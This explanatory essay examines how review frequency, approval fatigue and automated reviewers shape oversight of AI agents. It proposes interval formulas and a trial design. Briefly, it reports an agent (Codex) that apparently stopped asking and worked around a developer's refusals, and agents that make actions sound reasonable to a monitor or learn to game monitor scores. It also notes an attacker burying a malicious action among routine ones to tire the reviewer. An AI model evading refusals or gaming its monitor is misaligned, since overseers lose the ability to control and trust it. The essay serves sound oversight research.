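Suppose an agent proposes the same actions to two reviewers, one who refuses anything unusual and one who clicks "approve" without reading. The system with the first reviewer will look timid and the other will look reckless, although the agent is equally cautious in both. The review schedule can therefore change how cautiously the whole system acts by changing how the reviewer behaves, even if the agent never reacts to the schedule.

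### What the reviewer stands to lose

A person who approves one step at a time is in much the same position as Samuelson's colleague when he considered a single toss. Suppose an agent asks to use a fast but unreliable method. It saves 20 minutes 80% of the time and loses 40 minutes the other 20%, so it saves 8 minutes on average. A reviewer who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains values it at

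0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 2.25 × 40 = −2

and refuses. But ten such requests together save 80 minutes on average and lose time overall only 12% of the time. If the reviewer judged the total, they would approve all ten.

Some reasoning models give losses little or no extra weight, so a human reviewer may be more prone to myopic loss aversion than the agent. This is an inference from experiments in which people bet money, and reviewing an agent differs from betting in several ways.

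If a reviewer approves a step that breaks something, everyone can see the damage and who approved it, but nobody sees the time lost when they refuse a useful step. This gives the reviewer a reason to refuse, but it doesn't by itself make the frequency of review matter. A reviewer who gets blamed for failures and gets no credit for time saved should refuse every risky request, whether it comes alone or in a batch of ten. Batching can make the reviewer bolder only if they also get credit for the time saved, which can then offset the blame for failures.

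People who review their own agents also notice when a refusal holds up their work, which gives them a reason to approve. Someone who checks an agent on an employer's behalf and doesn't need the task finished is probably more inclined to refuse.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides indirect evidence. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

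| How participants supervised | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Decided only what an automated reviewer passed on | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance, then decided the rest | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The people who saw every action refused the most, as the inference predicts, but the 6-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The third group's task was quite different because its members first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and may have felt that setting rules had already protected them. Yan also added people to this group without random assignment.

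Participants never saw how an action turned out and had nothing of their own at stake, so the experiment can't show whether loss aversion caused the refusals. They also made only 18 decisions, which gave them little time to get tired of making them.

### Clicking "approve"

Most people who review agents at work seem to approve actions readily. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of single actions, which is higher than the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

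Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study of whether people would notice a dangerous request. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well early and late in a session.

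The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. However, most of the failure can't be due to fatigue within the session, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their own work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. The testers who had answered fifty requests may also have been the fastest to click, in which case the effect of fatigue is smaller than it looks. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default.

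Developers describe their own reviewing in more flattering terms. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring because the requests were so similar. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent.

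The survey also suggests that people review some requests more carefully than others. About 77% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle many requests, provided that people recognise the dangerous ones. The testers mostly didn't, even though the experimenters had chosen clearly dangerous commands.

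Many users also choose to reduce the number of permission requests they get. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users may still be supervising the agent. In Anthropic's earlier data, experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often.

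People seem more likely to object when they are asked about fewer, larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Part of this difference may be that people have stronger opinions about plans. But a reviewer who thinks about a decision can still end up following the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so 86% isn't an error rate. But it suggests that an expert's approval may add little independent judgement, even on decisions usually reserved for experts.

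### A model of a tired reviewer

If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions a coding agent might propose, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or a block. An automated filter gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score ran immediately, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

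The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Sending the reviewer more actions means that the filter lets fewer dangerous ones run unseen, but also that the reviewer tires sooner. Turan varied the cut-off to find the best compromise:

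| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing about two thirds of the actions was safer than reviewing all of them. The failure rates are high partly because Turan deliberately weighted the actions towards hard cases that the filter scored badly.

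Turan tested no human reviewers but assumed how quickly they tire, and presents the result as a consequence of that assumption. In the model, a fresh reviewer never misses anything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The modeled reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. Every request takes the same amount of attention, whether it covers one command or fifty changed files. The model therefore supports asking about fewer actions, but not combining the same actions into larger batches.

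Turan measured how much reviewers might disagree by having language models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87. If human reviewers differ nearly as much, the choice of reviewer could affect an agent's freedom more than the frequency of review does.

The simulation also covered an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones gave it a 40% chance of approval. When the filter sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 routine actions to have any chance. An agent could wear out its reviewer in the same way without meaning to, by working in many small steps.

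Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation based on real people. Suppose a reviewer who has to answer every request catches 5% of dangerous commands, as testers did late in a session, while one who answers few enough to stay fresh catches 17%. If the system asked about a random half of the commands and this kept the reviewer fresh, the reviewer would catch

0.5 × 17% = 8.5%

of all dangerous commands, more than by reviewing everything. The break-even point is about 29% of commands. Reviewing more often on paper can therefore mean less effective scrutiny, although in this example the reviewer misses more than 90% of dangerous commands either way. A filter that sent the riskier half would do better than a random choice.

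### Finding the fault in a large batch

Batching actions also cuts the number of requests, but gives the reviewer more to read each time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result was wrong, participants usually went through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the mistake, then corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed.

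Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One said the results were so far from what they wanted that the run had wasted their time. But the participants didn't ask for per-step review either, and one would rather have done the task alone than check every step.

In a larger experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes checking along the way and sometimes only once at the end. Checking along the way reduced task completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The results show that mistakes take longer to fix when people find them late, but not how many mistakes people overlook in a large batch, which matters more if the work is about to take effect.

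Code review, where programmers check a finished set of changes, can also be superficial. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI got fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people, and were merged into the shared code faster. The partly AI-written changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful.

Another drawback of long waits between reviews is that someone who reviews an agent's work once a day may be well rested but no longer understand it. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

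Automated reviewers don't get tired, but their accuracy still depends on what they have to read. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to make its actions sound reasonable. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that automated reviewers rejected more when judging longer series of actions, but became no better at separating faulty actions from sound ones.

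### What the agent hears

During a run, the agent mostly learns about its reviewer from the actions the reviewer refuses. Suppose 5 of every 100 actions it proposes are faulty. The next table compares three reviewers, with invented error rates:

| Reviewer | Faulty actions refused | Sound actions refused | Refusals per 100 actions | Refusals that were deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 9 | 46% |
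| Tired, approves by habit | 10% | 1% | 1.5 | 34% |
| Unsure, refuses to be safe | 95% | 80% | 81 | 6% |

The tired reviewer answers every request but refuses only one or two actions in a hundred, and nearly all the agent's faulty actions go ahead. The agent might take these approvals as permission to do similar things later in the run. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer sometimes makes this mistake, letting dangerous actions through because the user had approved something similar before. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the problem could also outlast the run, because developers may train later models on the judgements of people who had stopped paying attention.

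With the unsure reviewer, the agent learns little from its many refusals, because a refused action is hardly more likely to be faulty than any other. It learns even less if the reviewer rejects ten steps together without saying which one was wrong. The agent might retreat to trivial steps that nobody would refuse, which would look like caution, or it might treat refusals as obstacles and look for ways around them. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex. After a while, Codex stopped asking and continued with the work. The developer believed it had found a way around the refusals but couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. This is one person's recollection, and Codex may have found an acceptable alternative.

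Refusals can also change how often the user reviews actions, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after twenty refusals in a session. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach the limit after about 5,000 of them. If the reviewer blocked 10%, the agent would reach it after about 200. The user would then have to approve each step again, and might soon approve them without reading them.

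## How often should an agent's work be reviewed?

Most of what an agent does is reversible. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, someone can restore the old version, and the main loss is the time the agent spent building on its mistake. For work like this, a deployer can choose a review interval by weighing that lost time against the time reviews take. Irreversible actions need a different approach, because a review afterwards is too late to prevent the damage.

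### An interval for reversible work

Suppose a review takes c minutes. At each step there is a probability p that an error starts, and each later step until the next review then wastes w minutes. With a review every n steps, reviewing costs c/n minutes per step. An error starts about halfway through the batch on average, so it wastes roughly w × n/2 minutes. The total is

cost per step ≈ c/n + p·w·n/2

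A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/n² + p·w/2, is zero, which gives

n = √(2c/(p·w))

If a review takes 2 minutes, 2% of steps introduce an error, and each step after an error wastes 1 minute, then n is √200, or about 14 steps.

| Steps between reviews | Reviewing (minutes per step) | Wasted work (minutes per step) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
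| 1 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Reviewing at twice or half the frequency given by the formula costs only about 25% more, so a rough estimate of the error rate is enough.

Engineers have used the same formula since 1974 to decide how often a computer should save its progress during a long calculation. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. Total waste is lowest when the two kinds of waste are equal, as in the middle row of the table (*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, 2013). A deployer who doesn't know the error rate can therefore adjust the interval by comparing the two. If people spend more time reviewing than the agent wastes between an error and its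 discovery, they should review less often.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a related formula on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of steps wrong. A program checked its work at regular intervals and sent it back to the last correct point if it found an error. When each check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 calls to the model, the tested interval with the lowest total was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. The formula assumes that the agent redoes the whole batch after a failed check. In our example, that assumption would shorten the best interval from 14 steps to 9 if each step takes a minute.

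The experiment supports the arithmetic, but its checker never made a mistake. There is also some evidence from an experiment with people, in which Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed model to place the checks. Checking along the way reduced total time by about 29% when the agent's error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. This is a reason to review more often at the start of a task and less often once the agent is on course.

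### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a review takes two minutes however many steps it covers. Suppose instead that it takes half a minute to start a review and a tenth of a minute to read each step. Only the half minute affects the best interval, because the reviewer reads every step under any schedule. The best interval is then √(2 × 0.5/0.02), or about 7 steps. If starting a review took no time, the best schedule would be to review after every step.

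Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors present at each review, an error survives (1 − d)/d extra reviews on average, and the cost becomes

cost per step ≈ c/n + p·w·n × (1/2 + (1 − d)/d)

If each review is a fresh chance to notice errors, a reviewer who catches half of them should review every 8 steps instead of every 14. But in their study of long runs, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Someone who repeats the same check more often will probably keep missing the same defect.

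Approval fatigue is a reason to leave more steps between reviews. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors when reviewing every 14 steps but only a quarter when reviewing every 8. The shorter interval then raises the time lost to reviews and errors from 0.56 to 0.81 minutes per step, because the reviewer spends more time reviewing and misses more errors.

The formula also assumes the agent's error rate is the same under every schedule. If reviewing every 10 steps made the agent careful enough to cut its error rate from 2% to below about 1.7%, that schedule would take less time overall than reviewing every 14 steps. If each error also took 10 minutes to correct, a fall to just under 1.9% would be enough. But an agent that relied on its reviewer might make more errors under frequent review, which would favour a longer interval. The experiments so far don't show which happens, so a deployer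 has to measure it.

### Actions that need a gate

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database. There is a 1 in 500 chance that somebody still needs it, and rebuilding it would then take 50 hours, so the deletion loses 6 minutes on average. A review afterwards recovers none of this time, whether it comes one step later or fourteen. An approval gate that catches half of the harmful deletions saves 3 minutes on average, so it is worth having if each approval takes 2 minutes.

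If the reviewer catches only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the same gate saves about 1 minute, which is less than the time it takes. Gates therefore have to be rare enough for people to read the requests. This should be possible, since only about 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible. At that rate, an agent would reach about 8 gates in 1,000 steps, compared with about 71 routine reviews at one every 14 steps. For harm that can't sensibly be measured in minutes, such as an injury or a leak of medical records, a deployer should require a gate regardless of this calculation, and improve the reviewing if it is poor.

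It can be hard to tell which actions need a gate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation. A deployer should therefore gate actions based on what they can do, such as delete, pay, publish or grant access, rather than how large or technical they look.

The approval should also come immediately before the action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover between agents. Someone who approved a deletion an hour ago may not know that a colleague has since started using the database.

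Sometimes a deployer can make an action reversible instead of requiring approval first. The system could hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or move a file to a recovery folder instead of deleting it. The agent can then continue, as long as someone reviews its work before the delay ends.

### Which steps should people look at?

Reviewing at fixed intervals gives harmless steps as much attention as dangerous ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes other ways to trigger a review: the developer can list actions that always need one, the agent can ask for one when it is uncertain, or the system can call a person when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. A deployer can also choose steps to review at random.

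| What triggers a review | Useful for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A number of steps or minutes | Reversible work that may go off course | Harm between reviews |
| A risky type of action | Irreversible actions | Bad reasoning behind ordinary steps |
| The agent's uncertainty | Hard tasks and unclear requests | Confident mistakes |
| Random choice | Measuring the error rate | Most individual errors |

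Rules that flag risky or unusual actions work best when people can describe the danger in advance. Wang and colleagues, who built the coding monitor Cadence, also tested a monitor that stepped in when an agent's actions matched patterns such as repeating itself. The monitor never stepped in during 35 of the 152 runs in which the agent failed to fix a bug. In those 35 runs, the agent had often edited the wrong code or written a faulty fix, and neither mistake produced an unusual series of actions.

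An automated risk score can cover more cases, but people may still have to review almost every action. In Turan's test on deliberately difficult actions, catching every dangerous one required sending nearly all the safe ones for review too.

The best evidence for using uncertainty comes from a slightly different problem. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a small model operate a computer and hand over to a stronger model when it seemed likely to fail. They estimated this by comparing the small model's internal activity with records of its past successes and failures. Across four small models, this method raised the success rate by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points compared with handing over the same share of tasks at random. Timing also mattered, because on the tasks most likely to need help, the success rate was 64.6% when the estimate determined the moment of handover and 60.4%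 when the researchers shuffled the moments.

The signal was weak for individual steps, though. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61 for one model and 0.58 for another. Measuring it also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't usually provide for closed models. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to danger, since an agent can be certain that it should delete the wrong folder.

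A deployer can also adjust the interval between reviews during a run, as Cadence does, and some experimental evidence supports this. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the interval by six steps instead of two after each good check, the share of bugs solved fell from 42.3% to 34.0%. A deployer who relaxes reviews as a run goes well should therefore do so gradually.

Random checks also provide an estimate of the error rate used in the interval formula. Reviews of suspicious steps would overstate that rate. If people check 200 random steps and find 4 errors, the estimate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%. The best interval then lies between about 9 and 27 steps. That range is imprecise, but good enough for a first schedule.

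The system should randomly pick which steps to review, because an automated reviewer may not spread its effort sensibly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts for errors. Looking up all nine lines of a draft took 27 minutes, and a missed error wasted 10 hours. In 96% of reviews, the reviewers looked up every line or none. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% although it was 30%, they looked up about seven fewer lines per draft. If a deployer tells an automated reviewer that the agent is reliable, the reviewer may therefore check almost nothing.

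### What governments and their advisers recommend

Published recommendations broadly support combining these schedules. The report that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are. Between those points, people can watch the agent live, review its work in batches or use AI to help them. The Singapore government's framework names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

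The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but a good record under per-step approval may not predict how the agent will act when it is reviewed less often. The reviewer may have stopped the worst actions, or the agent may have been more careful because it expected a review. A deployer should test the agent under the looser schedule before relying on that record.

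Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, advise organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They leave the size of these limits to each organisation. If requests exceed the maximum load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The organisation should also track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent.

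They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. For errors taken from past work, experts with plenty of time should first establish the right answer. The organisation can then compare that answer with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

Testing a reviewer with a handful of planted errors can be misleading. A reviewer who catches only 17% of dangerous requests has an 84% chance of catching at least one of ten planted ones. Even with fifty planted errors, the measured catch rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The system must also block the planted actions itself in case the reviewer approves them.

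These recommendations are based mostly on current practice and known weaknesses of human oversight, not on trials that compared review schedules. They are also more about whether people can catch an agent's mistakes than about how reviews might change the agent.

### Choices that affect caution

*Judging the total or the worst step.* If a coding agent skips ten release checks and breaks one release, the batch may still save time overall, but its worst step is a broken release. If only time is at stake, judging the total encourages the agent to take risks that are worthwhile on average. But if a broken release could injure someone, time saved elsewhere shouldn't make up for it. A deployer can judge ordinary work by its total and harmful actions separately, so that one minor fault doesn't fail the whole batch. This advice rests on reasoning, and it matters only if the agent knows the rule or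 was trained under it.

In the largest experiments on people, the chance to revise a choice affected risk-taking more than seeing results did. A deployer who wants information without making the agent more timid could therefore have it send progress reports and keep working without waiting for a decision. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers also be able to stop the agent and reverse its actions, so that they can intervene if a report worries them. Nobody has yet shown that the chance to revise a choice also affects agents more than seeing results does.

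If a reviewer replies only "Denied", the agent has to guess whether the reviewer objects to the command, the goal or the timing. A more useful refusal might be "Don't publish this version by any route until the check passes. You may investigate the failure or ask me." This rules out other ways of taking the same risk without discouraging safe work. The experiments on coding agents support explaining the mistake when sending back a step, although they didn't measure caution. Approvals need limits too. An agent that is allowed to delete one folder shouldn't treat that as permission to delete similar ones.

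Records of an agent's work should count a justified stop as a success and an unnecessary one as a failure. If a deployer counts only completed tasks, an agent that stops because a payment looks fraudulent has failed. A deployer who uses that count to choose between two models will tend to pick the less cautious one, even without training either. If the records later feed into training, the agent may learn to get good scores from its monitor. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of training for this reason, so someone should judge the stops independently.

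### A trial that a deployer could run

A deployer can directly test how review frequency affects an agent's caution by giving it the same tasks under two schedules, such as a review after every step and a review after every 14 steps. The tasks should run on copies of real systems with no outside connection, and each should offer a risky shortcut and a safer route. Some shortcuts should fail often but do minor harm, and others should fail rarely but do serious harm, because a schedule could make an agent bolder about one kind and more cautious about the other.

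In the first part of the trial, the reviews should contain no advice, so that only the schedule differs. After each step or batch, the agent receives the same one-sentence notice that a reviewer has looked at its recent steps. The instructions describe both schedules in equally neutral words, without extra warnings about danger. Each run starts in a new session, so nothing carries over from the other schedule.

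People who don't know which schedule applied should then count three things:

- **Harmful actions.** The agent chose something that an informed person would have forbidden. This includes actions that a gate would have stopped, but the records should show separately which ones went ahead.
- **Needless requests.** The agent asked for permission that it already had, or asked about something that didn't matter.
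- **Unfinished work.** The agent left out part of a task that it could have done safely. Justified stops don't count.

Suppose a trial with 200 tasks gave these invented results:

| Tasks with at least one | Review after every step | Review after every 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 18 | 30 |
| Needless request | 41 | 15 |
| Unfinished part | 22 | 12 |

Here frequent review has made the agent more cautious. Harmful actions occurred in 12 fewer tasks, but needless requests occurred in 26 more and unfinished work in 10 more. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful action is than either of the other two. In Turan's simulation, letting through one of the most dangerous actions counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the drop in harmful actions easily outweighs the other two increases. If a harmful action is only twice as bad, it doesn't.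 The deployer should choose the ratio before seeing the results. If harmful actions had fallen while the other two counts stayed the same, the agent might have become better at spotting danger instead of more cautious in general.

Since each task runs under both schedules, the deployer can compare the results in pairs, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared Cadence with other monitors. Suppose the agent did something harmful on 10 tasks under both schedules, on 8 only under per-step review and on 20 only under batched review. Only the last 28 tasks show a difference between the schedules. If the schedule had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 20 would happen about 4% of the time. With half as many tasks, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 10 would happen about 18% of the time, so a small trial could easily be inconclusive.

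The second part of the trial uses real reviewers who can approve, refuse and explain, to show how the whole system performs. Each reviewer should work under both schedules, with half starting on each. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a useful model. They placed errors at different points in the tasks, changed the content between schedules so that people couldn't rely on memory, and included a task without an error so that people wouldn't always expect one. Sessions should be as long as a normal working day, or the trial will miss the effects of fatigue.

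The deployer should repeat the first part after switching to a new model, because models can respond differently to the same oversight.
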